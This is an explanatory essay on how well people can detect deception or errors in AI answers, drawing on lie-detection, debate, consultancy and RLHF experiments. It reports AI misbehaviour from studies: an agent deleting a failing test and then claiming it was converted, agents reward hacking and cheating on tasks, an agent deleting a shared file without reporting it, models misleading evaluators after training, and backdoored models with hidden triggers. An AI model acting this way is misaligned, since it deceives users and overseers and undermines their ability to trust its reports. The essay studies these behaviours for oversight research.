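Two of the four models date from 2024, and none was among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Claude-sonnet-4-6 was the most accurate of the four, so newer models may do better. Labelled examples of lies and truths may also help. Markowitz and Levine gave the models none, but they cite a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which models did better after seeing them, and accuracy reached nearly 80% on courtroom statements. In the same study, accuracy was only slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Someone who relies on such a system therefore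 needs to know how accurate it is on the kind of statement she is judging.

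## Whether lie-detection findings apply to AI answers

In the experiments with AI advisers, people made the statements and the AI system helped to judge them. When someone asks a chatbot about a symptom or a tax rule, the AI system makes the statement, and the user has to decide for themselves whether to rely on it. The lie-detection results seem to predict that the user will do little better than chance. Whether those results apply depends on what the user is trying to judge and what they can do besides read the answer.

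### Lying, being wrong and being a machine

A user might want to know whether the sender is lying, whether the statement is true, or whether a machine produced it. These can vary independently:

| Statement | Is the sender lying? | Is it true? | Did a machine produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sartre's prisoner names the place where his comrade happens to be | Yes | Yes | No |
| A seller misremembers a car's mileage | No | No | No |
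| A chatbot gives the correct tax rate | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot invents a reference that looks real | Usually not | No | Yes |
| An AI agent reports converting a test that it deleted | Hard to tell | No | Yes |

In most experiments with human liars, the senders knew the facts, so a receiver who spotted a lie also learned the truth. But AI systems often state falsehoods without trying to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. That excludes mistakes and hallucinations (plausible inventions such as the reference in the table). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of that model, similarly covers hallucinations and deceiving users in separate sections.

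Even when a model has the right information and says something else, it may not be lying in the ordinary sense. Smith and colleagues discuss a test in which the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its upright posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini was so hard to talk out of this that Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed what it believed, in which case its false answers were sincere.

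The last row of the table comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real sessions with AI agents that write software. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that the tests had been converted. This is closer to a lie, because the best evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what someone claims. A chatbot that only talks provides no such evidence. But the agent may have written a cheerful summary out of learned habit, without aiming to make this user believe anything in particular.

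Most users care more about whether an AI's answer is true than whether it is meant to deceive. If most false answers are honest errors, even excellent lie detection would miss most of them.

Recognising AI-generated media is a different skill from detecting lies. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers in which 86,155 people tried to tell AI-generated media from real media. Average accuracy was 55.5%, not significantly above chance, and for text it was 52%. These figures are close to Bond and DePaulo's 54%, but correctly identifying a paragraph as AI-written does not show whether it is true, and chatbot users already know that a machine wrote the answer.

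### Debate and the human judge

Developers have a version of the user's problem, because they train AI systems partly on people's ratings of answers. If raters cannot tell a good answer from a convincing bad one, training will reward both. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, discuss a proposed remedy called debate:

1. Two AI systems receive a question and argue for different answers.
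2. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
3. Training rewards the winner, so each system learns to make the arguments that people find most convincing.

In one example, two AI systems debate where a user should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The judge did not need to know about expedited passports beforehand. If both systems are good at foreseeing which arguments will win, the exchange is also evidence about the arguments they left out, because the first system would have raised a stronger objection to Bali if it had one.

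The debate proposal depends on the hypothesis that the most convincing arguments lead to true answers, so Irving and Askell ask whether people are good enough judges. They suspect that judges above some threshold can follow arguments they could not have invented and will drop a bias once a debater points it out, while judges below it accept whatever flatters their biases, which debaters learn to exploit. Debate would then make good judges better and poor judges worse. Irving and Askell call this model only an intuition. The range between good and poor judges could be very wide, or the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges would often not be good enough.

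Majority voting, which they suggest as one way to combine judges, has such a threshold at 50%. If 101 people judge independently, the majority will be right about 79% of the time when each person is right 54% of the time, but only 21% of the time when each is right 46% of the time. Real judges are not independent, however, because they all read the same debate, and a convincing falsehood can mislead most of them at once.

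We can't tell from Bond and DePaulo's 54% accuracy figure whether people fall above or below the threshold, because the judging conditions were different. Their receivers usually heard only one side and couldn't check what they were told, whereas a debate judge hears objections to each claim and may be able to look up some facts. Researchers have since tested human judges in debates directly.

Irving and Askell proposed starting with debate experiments in which people take the place of the AI debaters, one honest and one lying. They warned that these experiments could make debate look better than it is, because human liars have "tells", such as their tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time they need to make up a plausible lie. A judge who notices these tells will favour the honest debater for reasons that would not apply to an AI system.

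In one game, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one pixel that each player revealed. The honest player usually won. But the judge could also identify the honest player by asking each to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for someone describing a real dog and hard for someone inventing a cat. This test might not work on an AI system, which might invent details as quickly as it could describe real ones.

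The same warning applies to Belot and van de Ven's card game. Irving and Askell say that people cannot usefully debate a coin flip that the judge has no way to check. Buyers likewise could not check the colour of a seller's hidden card, so anything they learned from recommendations to choose red must have come from how sellers behaved or phrased things. The detection gap of 0.12 might therefore not carry over at all to an AI seller.

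Showing judges a written transcript removes some tells but can cause other errors. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout believed the lying expert because they had misunderstood the question. The honest expert did not know this and so never corrected them. Letting the judge ask questions fixed the problem in a second debate.

### Why AI deception could be harder to notice

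Bond and DePaulo found that people detected lies about as well from transcripts as from sound and video. The lack of a face or voice in an AI system's written answers is therefore a weaker reason for pessimism about detecting deception than it seems.

A more important difference is that a language model can write a fluent false answer without the signs of incompetence, ambivalence or implausibility that make people suspicious. It can also supply as much detail as anyone wants, so although detail is perhaps the best cue to human honesty, it may be a poor guide to the honesty of an AI answer. Lie-detection methods that make lying mentally tiring have no obvious equivalent for language models.

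Training may also select for answers that people fail to question. Irving and Askell note that a system trained on human judgments might have no standard for truth other than the answers people rate highest, and that advanced systems may give answers that are wrong in ways people don't easily notice. The senders in lie-detection experiments were mostly ordinary people with no practice, who differed widely in how believable they were. Training that rewards approval is more like choosing the most believable sender out of thousands. If so, the average accuracy of 54% with human senders overstates how well people can judge AI answers, at least on questions where raters were easy to mislead.

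Users also know little about what a model is trying to achieve, if anything, whereas buyers in the card game knew exactly which choice paid the seller. Smith and colleagues observe that even with animals, researchers can usually assume motives such as finding food or escaping danger, and infer the animal's beliefs from them. They are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of language models.

In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two AI suspects about an invented crime, asking each up to four questions. Both suspects ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but one had instructions that allowed it to deceive and the other had instructions to answer truthfully. Players picked the deceptive one in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%.

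The festival result is almost exactly the 57% that Bond and DePaulo's data predict for a choice between one liar and one honest sender. The agreement is partly luck, since chance could move the festival result by about five points either way, and the players had a whole conversation to judge from rather than one short statement.

The deceptive suspect did have tells:

| | Truthful suspect | Deceptive suspect |
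|---|---|---|
| Questions put back to the player, per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Answers containing a hedge such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Average length in words | 75.1 | 70.7 |

A simple statistical model using these features and the number of ellipses picked the deceptive suspect in 75.6% of games not used to fit it. Choosing the suspect with the shorter answers would have been right 60.8% of the time. Players seem to have concentrated on content instead. Those who asked about specific facts of the case did no better than the others. Those who accused a suspect directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who did not, but chance could explain the difference. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average.

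These results show that a deceptive AI system can display signs of deception and that people can miss them, but they don't provide a general rule for detecting one. All the games used one model and three stories, and the deceptive suspect was following instructions to play that part. Another model might show different signs, and training could remove the ones people dislike.

### What users can do besides read the answer

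Other differences favour the user. People usually discover real lies through evidence rather than the liar's manner, and evidence about an AI answer is often available immediately. A user can open the source that a chatbot cites, run the code it wrote or look up the tax rate elsewhere, whereas the buyers in the card game could not turn over the card. For claims that can be checked this way, the 54% accuracy figure applies to users who choose not to check.

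A user can also repeat a question in a new conversation, where the model may have no record of its earlier answer, whereas a human liar remembers her story and can stick to it. Smith and colleagues say that questioning a model is often enough to establish what it believes, provided its answers stay consistent when the wording changes. Inconsistent answers are therefore a useful warning that a model is guessing. Consistent answers are less informative, because a model may keep repeating a false fact it learned or a lie it is sustaining. In the festival game, about 65% of players asked both suspects largely the same questions, with no clear benefit.

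Asking a model directly whether it has lied works well on some of today's models, because models trained to lie often do little to hide it. Smith and colleagues do not expect this to last, and direct questioning already fails in some settings. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which five leading models took forbidden shortcuts in computer-security tasks. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

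Mechanical checking avoids the problem of trust most completely. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer program check every step against the rules of logic. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted the announcement of a Lean proof made with Anthropic's Claude. A reader can accept such a proof without judging whether Claude is honest or competent. She needs only to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem she cares about.

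Few AI answers can be checked as strictly as Lean checks a proof, and AI agents can aim to pass a weaker check instead of doing the work well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told teams of AI agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated to pass. Passing tests may therefore be weaker evidence of good work than passing Lean, because the tests cover only part of what the user wants.

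Lie-detection findings are most relevant to AI answers that a user cannot check, such as advice about a decision whose outcome she will learn years later, and least relevant when a reliable check is easy.

### How much a suspicion is worth

When a user cannot check an AI's answer and has to rely on her impression, how often she is right when she suspects deception depends on the base rate of deception. AI systems seem to differ widely in how often they misbehave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

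Cheating on a task differs from lying to a user, because an agent can cheat and admit it, or do honest work and exaggerate the result. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and filed no report. The deletion would have broken a rule even if the agent had reported it. Gray Swan scores sycophancy and manipulative design separately from cheating. This section uses the cheating rates only as examples of a low and a high base rate.

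A second assumption is that people judge AI systems as they judge each other. Bond and DePaulo's receivers caught 47% of lies and wrongly disbelieved 39% of truths. If a user flags deceptive and honest outputs at these rates, and b is the share of outputs that are deceptive, Bayes' rule gives

share of flags that are right = 0.47b / [0.47b + 0.39(1 − b)]

With b at 0.8%, 80 of every 10,000 outputs are deceptive, and she flags about 38 of them. She also flags about 3,869 of the 9,920 honest ones, so about 1% of her flags are correct. The middle row of the table uses a rate for behavior closer to lying. Zhang found severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8% of the sessions in one public collection.

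| Deceptive outputs | Flags that are right | Unflagged outputs that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 62.8% | 67.0% | 59.5% |

In every row, her judgment barely changes the estimate she would have made from the base rate alone, because a flag multiplies the odds of deception by only 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. Anyone using the worst system should distrust the outputs that seem fine almost as much as those that seem suspicious.

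People would probably come to trust a system that rarely deceived them, but their suspicions would not become much more reliable. If a user with a d′ of 0.24, the average in Bond and DePaulo's data, flagged only 5% of honest outputs, she would catch about 8% of deceptive ones. If 0.8% of all outputs were deceptive, 1.3% of her flags would be correct, instead of 1.0%.

Knowing the base rate would help more than reading closely, but it is hard to find out. Zhang's figure of 1.8% fell to 0.1% in sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, but such agents rarely cheated when working alone. A rate measured in one setting may therefore be badly wrong for another, even for the same model.

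If 0.8% of AI outputs are deceptive and a user catches 47% of those, at least half of her flags will be right only if she wrongly flags no more than about four in every thousand honest outputs. No group of people in the lie-detection literature comes near that false-alarm rate when judging strangers by what they say. A user might come near it by opening a cited source to check whether it contains the quoted sentence.

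## Experiments in which people check AI answers

The estimates of how often a suspicion about an AI answer is right are based on error rates from people judging one another. Several research groups have directly measured how well people judge AI answers, and found that participants were right about 40% to 90% of the time, depending largely on what they could check and how much time they had.

### Training a model on human approval

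Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate the ratings, and developers train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged small models' answers before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.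 They could run the program and write tests for it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from a model with or without RLHF.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the passages. One imitated people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other imitated judgments of this kind of answer. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

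| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

*On problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

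Approval rose in all three comparisons, but the answers became hardly any more correct. With the specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. They were not simply careless, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

The untrained model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. Inconsistency is one of the cues that make people suspicious of human speakers, and training removed this cue but did not correct the error.

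The results for programs were similar. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to read, and the evaluator could find its mistake.

### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training behind these results was not ordinary, so the results may not show that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages at all, so they could not recognise a correct answer. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the training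 could reward only persuasiveness.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, and the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. That pattern may therefore depend on details of the first experiment.

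*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that many developers cut long texts this way, and that withholding the passage imitates the conditions of real raters, who have no time to check long documents.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so the evaluators' mistakes are still good evidence that people with a passage in front of them can accept most of the wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right. The mistakes are much weaker evidence about how often normal training produces such a model. The programming result may be more reliable. The training cut short about a third of the problems, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

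*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern in different tests. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, far more than before. On political questions, the model also used about 10% more "weasel words", vague phrases that avoid commitment. These figures don't measure how many readers would have believed the answers.

### One adviser or two

Researchers testing the debate proposal usually compare it with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Consultancy resembles Belot and van de Ven's game because both have one informed speaker whose claim may be false.

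Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science-fiction stories. The judge had not read the story. Debaters and advisers had, and they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could comment and ask questions after each round and decided when to stop. The 19 participants were all from New York University, and 12 were members of its debating team.

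| Who argued | Sessions | Judge chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% |
| One person | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 against GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 alone | 76 | 80% |

With human experts, a second speaker raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, which is only just significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added the single-adviser condition partway through, and the mix of participants changed over the months, so the two conditions are not strictly comparable. With GPT-4, debate had no detectable effect on accuracy.

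Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, which was one of the tells that Irving and Askell had worried about, so the researchers also didn't show the judge either statement until both were ready.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clearer result with AI debaters. They used the same kind of question and a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the system kept the one it rated most persuasive. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing one adviser, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

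These judges were more practised than most users. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21 of them, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The judges then practised for weeks before the final test, in which they made 953 judgments.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, using language models as judges. The judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. If this holds for people, a user who relies on one chatbot may become easier to mislead as chatbots become more persuasive, while a user who hears both sides may not.

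Judging a single adviser is hard because the judge hears only one side, which makes this setup an easy baseline for debate to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that researchers who trained models to debate found a stronger baseline in "double consultancy", in which the judge gets an argument for each answer but the two sides don't respond to each other. Part of debate's advantage over a single adviser may therefore come from the judge seeing two arguments.

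### What quotations add

Judges in both experiments knew nothing about the stories except what the speakers told them. Without quotations, a dishonest debater asked why a character left home could invent a scene that explains it. The honest debater could say that the scene doesn't exist, but the judge couldn't tell who was right. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can show evidence that the judge can trust.

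When the software marks genuine quotations, a dishonest debater cannot pass off invented text as a quotation. She can still choose a misleading extract, but her opponent can quote the sentence that follows it. A judge with a single adviser has no second debater to supply the missing context. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest adviser in 52% of the wrong decisions involving human advisers.

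Judges' accuracy depended less on how much evidence they saw than on who chose it. Single human advisers quoted 5.8% of the story and pairs of debaters quoted 3.5%, yet judges were less accurate with the single advisers. GPT-4 quoted much less per round than people did and often repeated itself, which may be why adding a second copy of it did not make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues likewise found that when judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the honest side had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

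Debate also works only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier cases in which debate failed. In two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer questions about stories. In later work with language models as judges, debate did not consistently beat answering directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

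The high scores come from experiments that combined a large knowledge gap with reliable quotations, which gave the judge missing information in a form they could trust. A knowledge gap alone is not enough, because it also makes the judge easier to fool.

### Questions on which people already have views

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Most people already had opinions on these, whereas judges of unfamiliar stories start with none. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among judges who read an AI debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who heard a single AI adviser.

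A single adviser reduced accuracy most among people with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%. When the adviser disagreed with their first answer, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. The adviser persuaded many of these people to abandon a correct first answer.

Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 507 participants recruited online. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements, then read a debate or questioned one adviser, and chose again. Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words, and there was no hidden text to quote from.

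Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their beliefs. In their main comparison, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with one adviser. This is only modest support, because the percentages imply that the debate group had just 92 people, and a group that small could easily score 57.6% even if its true accuracy were 50%. The group also started unusually low, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% if everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again.

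Two other groups in the study also read a debate on their question before discussing it. Across all three groups, the 324 participants went from 48% correct to 59%. This is firmer evidence that debate helped, but the gain is about 10 points rather than 16, and the final score is far below Khan and colleagues' 88%.

The two experiments also differ in the judges' training, the length of the arguments and the subject matter, so the lack of quotations cannot explain the whole difference in their results. But the lack of quotations would have made the judges' task harder, because a reader who knows nothing about a technology cannot tell an accurate description from an invented one if neither debater can show her a source.

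Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy in this experiment, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Klein and Epley, by contrast, had found that groups detected lies better if they talked first. Combining judges' separate answers worked better than discussion. When Carro and colleagues formed groups from the data and gave confident judges more weight, the groups' decisions were 45.8% correct before the debate and 65.3% correct after it.

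### Length, wording and confidence

People cannot check every answer, so they need to know which ones to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's explanations and asked how likely its answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when answers with longer explanations were no more likely to be right. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

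An answer's length and tone can affect how much people trust it without indicating whether it is true. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved of flawed answers that were long, assertive or flattering. In their own experiment, people who evaluated the trained model's answers about passages more often said they were 100% confident in a wrong answer. Programmers more often said 75%, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

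Hearing only one side also seems to make people overconfident. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges tended to become more confident after hearing from a single adviser, whether or not they were right. After a debate, their confidence matched their accuracy better.

Michael and colleagues' scoring system shows what overconfidence can cost. Their judges stated a probability for each answer. If a judge gave the right answer probability p, her score was

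log₂(p) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who says 50% at once and stops scores −1. One who ends up 95% sure scores about −0.07 if she is right and −4.3 if she is wrong, before the penalty for extra rounds. Judges of single human advisers were right 74% of the time but scored −1.24 on average, worse than if they had said 50% at once. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 of that low score, and most of the rest comes from confident mistakes. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

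Confidence was still useful in debates, because judges were right more often when they felt surer:

| Experiment | All judgments correct | Confident judgments correct | Which judgments count as confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 84% | 88% | At least 95% sure |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debate | 88% | 94% | At least 75% sure (65% of questions) |
| Carro and colleagues, AI debate | 61% | 75% | At least 85 out of 100 (28% of judgments) |

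The row for Carro and colleagues combines the group that only read a debate with groups that also discussed it. All three differences are in the direction a user would want. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's news experiment, by contrast, receivers did no better on the videos they chose to bet on. An argument with quotations may give people grounds for confidence that they can't get from a stranger's manner. But in Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were still wrong 12% of the time.

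In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence of AI models rather than readers. They asked models to rate how likely each of their answers was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. The two ratings differed for deceptive answers. When the researchers told Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to give false answers and report the highest confidence it could justify, it rated its deceptive answers in one test at 0.85 out of 1 for defensibility and 0.05 for truth.

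Readers see an answer's arguments but usually don't see a separate estimate of whether it is true. In one study, 22 students rated how confident 231 answers sounded. Answers that the model rated as easier to defend tended to sound more confident, but the correlation was fairly weak (0.32). Answers that the students considered deceptive sounded almost as confident as the others (7.4 versus 7.9 out of 10).

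In another part of the study, students read pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt and chose the one more likely to influence them. In 37 of 47 choices (79%), they picked the answer that the model had rated as easier to defend. With so few choices, the true share could be anywhere from 64% to 89%. One answer in each pair came from an ordinary model and the other from a version trained to prefer unethical options, so the answers may have differed in other ways that influenced the students. Because both answers were deceptive, the result doesn't measure how often the students would have spotted deception.

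### Agreement is not accuracy

The students in Asad and colleagues' study also labelled answers as deceptive or not, and their labels closely matched those of an AI monitor. They agreed with 94% of the monitor's deception flags, and the monitor flagged 89% of the answers they considered deceptive. These figures measure agreement between the students and the monitor, so they don't show what share of deceptive answers people recognise.

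There is no independent record of which answers were really deceptive, so agreement between a person and the monitor doesn't prove that either is right. Both could mistake an honest error for an attempt to mislead. The students had also read the model's reasoning, which may contain an explicit plan to mislead and which many users never see. Three other AI systems judged a sample of 600 answers and agreed with the monitor on 70% to 82% of them. Asad and colleagues note that this also measures agreement, not accuracy.

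Experiments in which researchers know the right answer avoid this problem. For example, Michael and colleagues knew which answer each adviser was told to defend, so they could count how often dishonest advisers succeeded.

### Warnings, questions and sources

Dishonest human advisers in that experiment deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 succeeded only 13% of the time, and judges did worse when it was honest, choosing the right answer in 74% of those sessions. They could spot its lies because they were clumsy, but its honest arguments were sometimes too weak to convince them. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 13% is a poor guide to what current systems could do. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who talked to a much newer model were right about half the time, no better than before the conversation.

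Judges with a single adviser knew that the adviser was as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one, which is a stronger warning than most chatbot users get. They were still fooled by 40% of the human deceptions. All the judges in these experiments were warned, so the results don't show how much worse people would do without a warning.

In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), people debated AI systems on subjects such as whether cats are better than dogs. Those who knew or suspected that they were facing an AI system were more critical of its arguments, which hints that a warning could have the same effect. The debate questions had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the more critical people were also more accurate.

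Letting judges ask questions has helped only sometimes. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, careful questioning sometimes forced a dishonest adviser to reveal the decisive passage, but judges often didn't know what to ask for.

Asking a model how likely its answer is to be true deserves more testing. Asad and colleagues did this in tests where nobody had told the model to lie, and used its replies to rank its answers from most to least suspicious. A random deceptive answer ranked as more suspicious than a random non-deceptive one 86% to 88% of the time for Qwen3-32B, and 72% to 83% of the time for GLM-4.7-Flash. The "deceptive" labels came from the AI monitor, so they share its mistakes.

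Asking a model how likely its answer is to be true also fails when training has changed what the model reports as true. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers an average probability of about 0.85 of being true, which would have made a user who asked more confident in a false answer.

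Access to the source is the most promising help, but people need time to use it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage and still accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, because three minutes was too little time to search several thousand words and check an argument against them. People with the text and no time limit answer difficult questions from the same collection correctly 89% of the time. A verified quotation reduces the searching a reader has to do, and an opponent who quotes evidence for the other side reduces it further.

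### Why these figures cannot be set directly against 54%

Single-speaker experiments are the easiest to compare with lie-detection experiments. If right and wrong claims are equally common, the usual formula converts the judge's accuracy into a detection gap.

| Experiment | What the judge had to go on | Accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo, human lies | A short statement | 54% | 0.08 |
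| Belot and van de Ven, red recommendations | A meeting with the seller | 56% | 0.12 |
| Wen and colleagues, before training* | The passage and three minutes | 59% | 0.18 |
| Wen and colleagues, after training* | The passage and three minutes | 52% | 0.04 |
| Carro and colleagues, one AI adviser | Arguments and questions | 49% | About 0 |
| Michael and colleagues, one human adviser | Quotations and questions | 74% | 0.48 |
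| Khan and colleagues, one AI adviser | Quotations and questions | 78% | 0.56 |

*With the general reward. About half the model's answers were right, so the conversion is approximate.

The large gaps at the bottom of the table do not show that people are good at noticing when an AI system lies, because a judge who sees a genuine quotation can work out the answer without assessing the adviser's honesty. Prior knowledge can also produce a gap. Khan and colleagues' judges could get 60% right from the question alone, so a judge who ignored the adviser would already have a gap of 0.20.

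The 52% score for finding errors in arguments by Wen and colleagues' models may not be comparable to the similar 54% score for spotting liars, because the models may have been mistaken rather than lying.

Debate results should be compared with a different baseline. A person with ordinary lie-detection skill would be right 57% of the time when choosing between one liar and one honest speaker. Accuracy in debates about stories was well above that, at 84% and 88%, while accuracy in Carro and colleagues' main group was almost equal to it, at 57.6%.

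Researchers also chose hard questions. Michael and colleagues kept only those that needed more than a sentence or two of context and that most readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the text. People often ask chatbots easier questions, and the answers are often right. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, a user who believes every answer will be right more often than Khan and colleagues' trained judges were after reading a debate, but will also believe all its mistakes.
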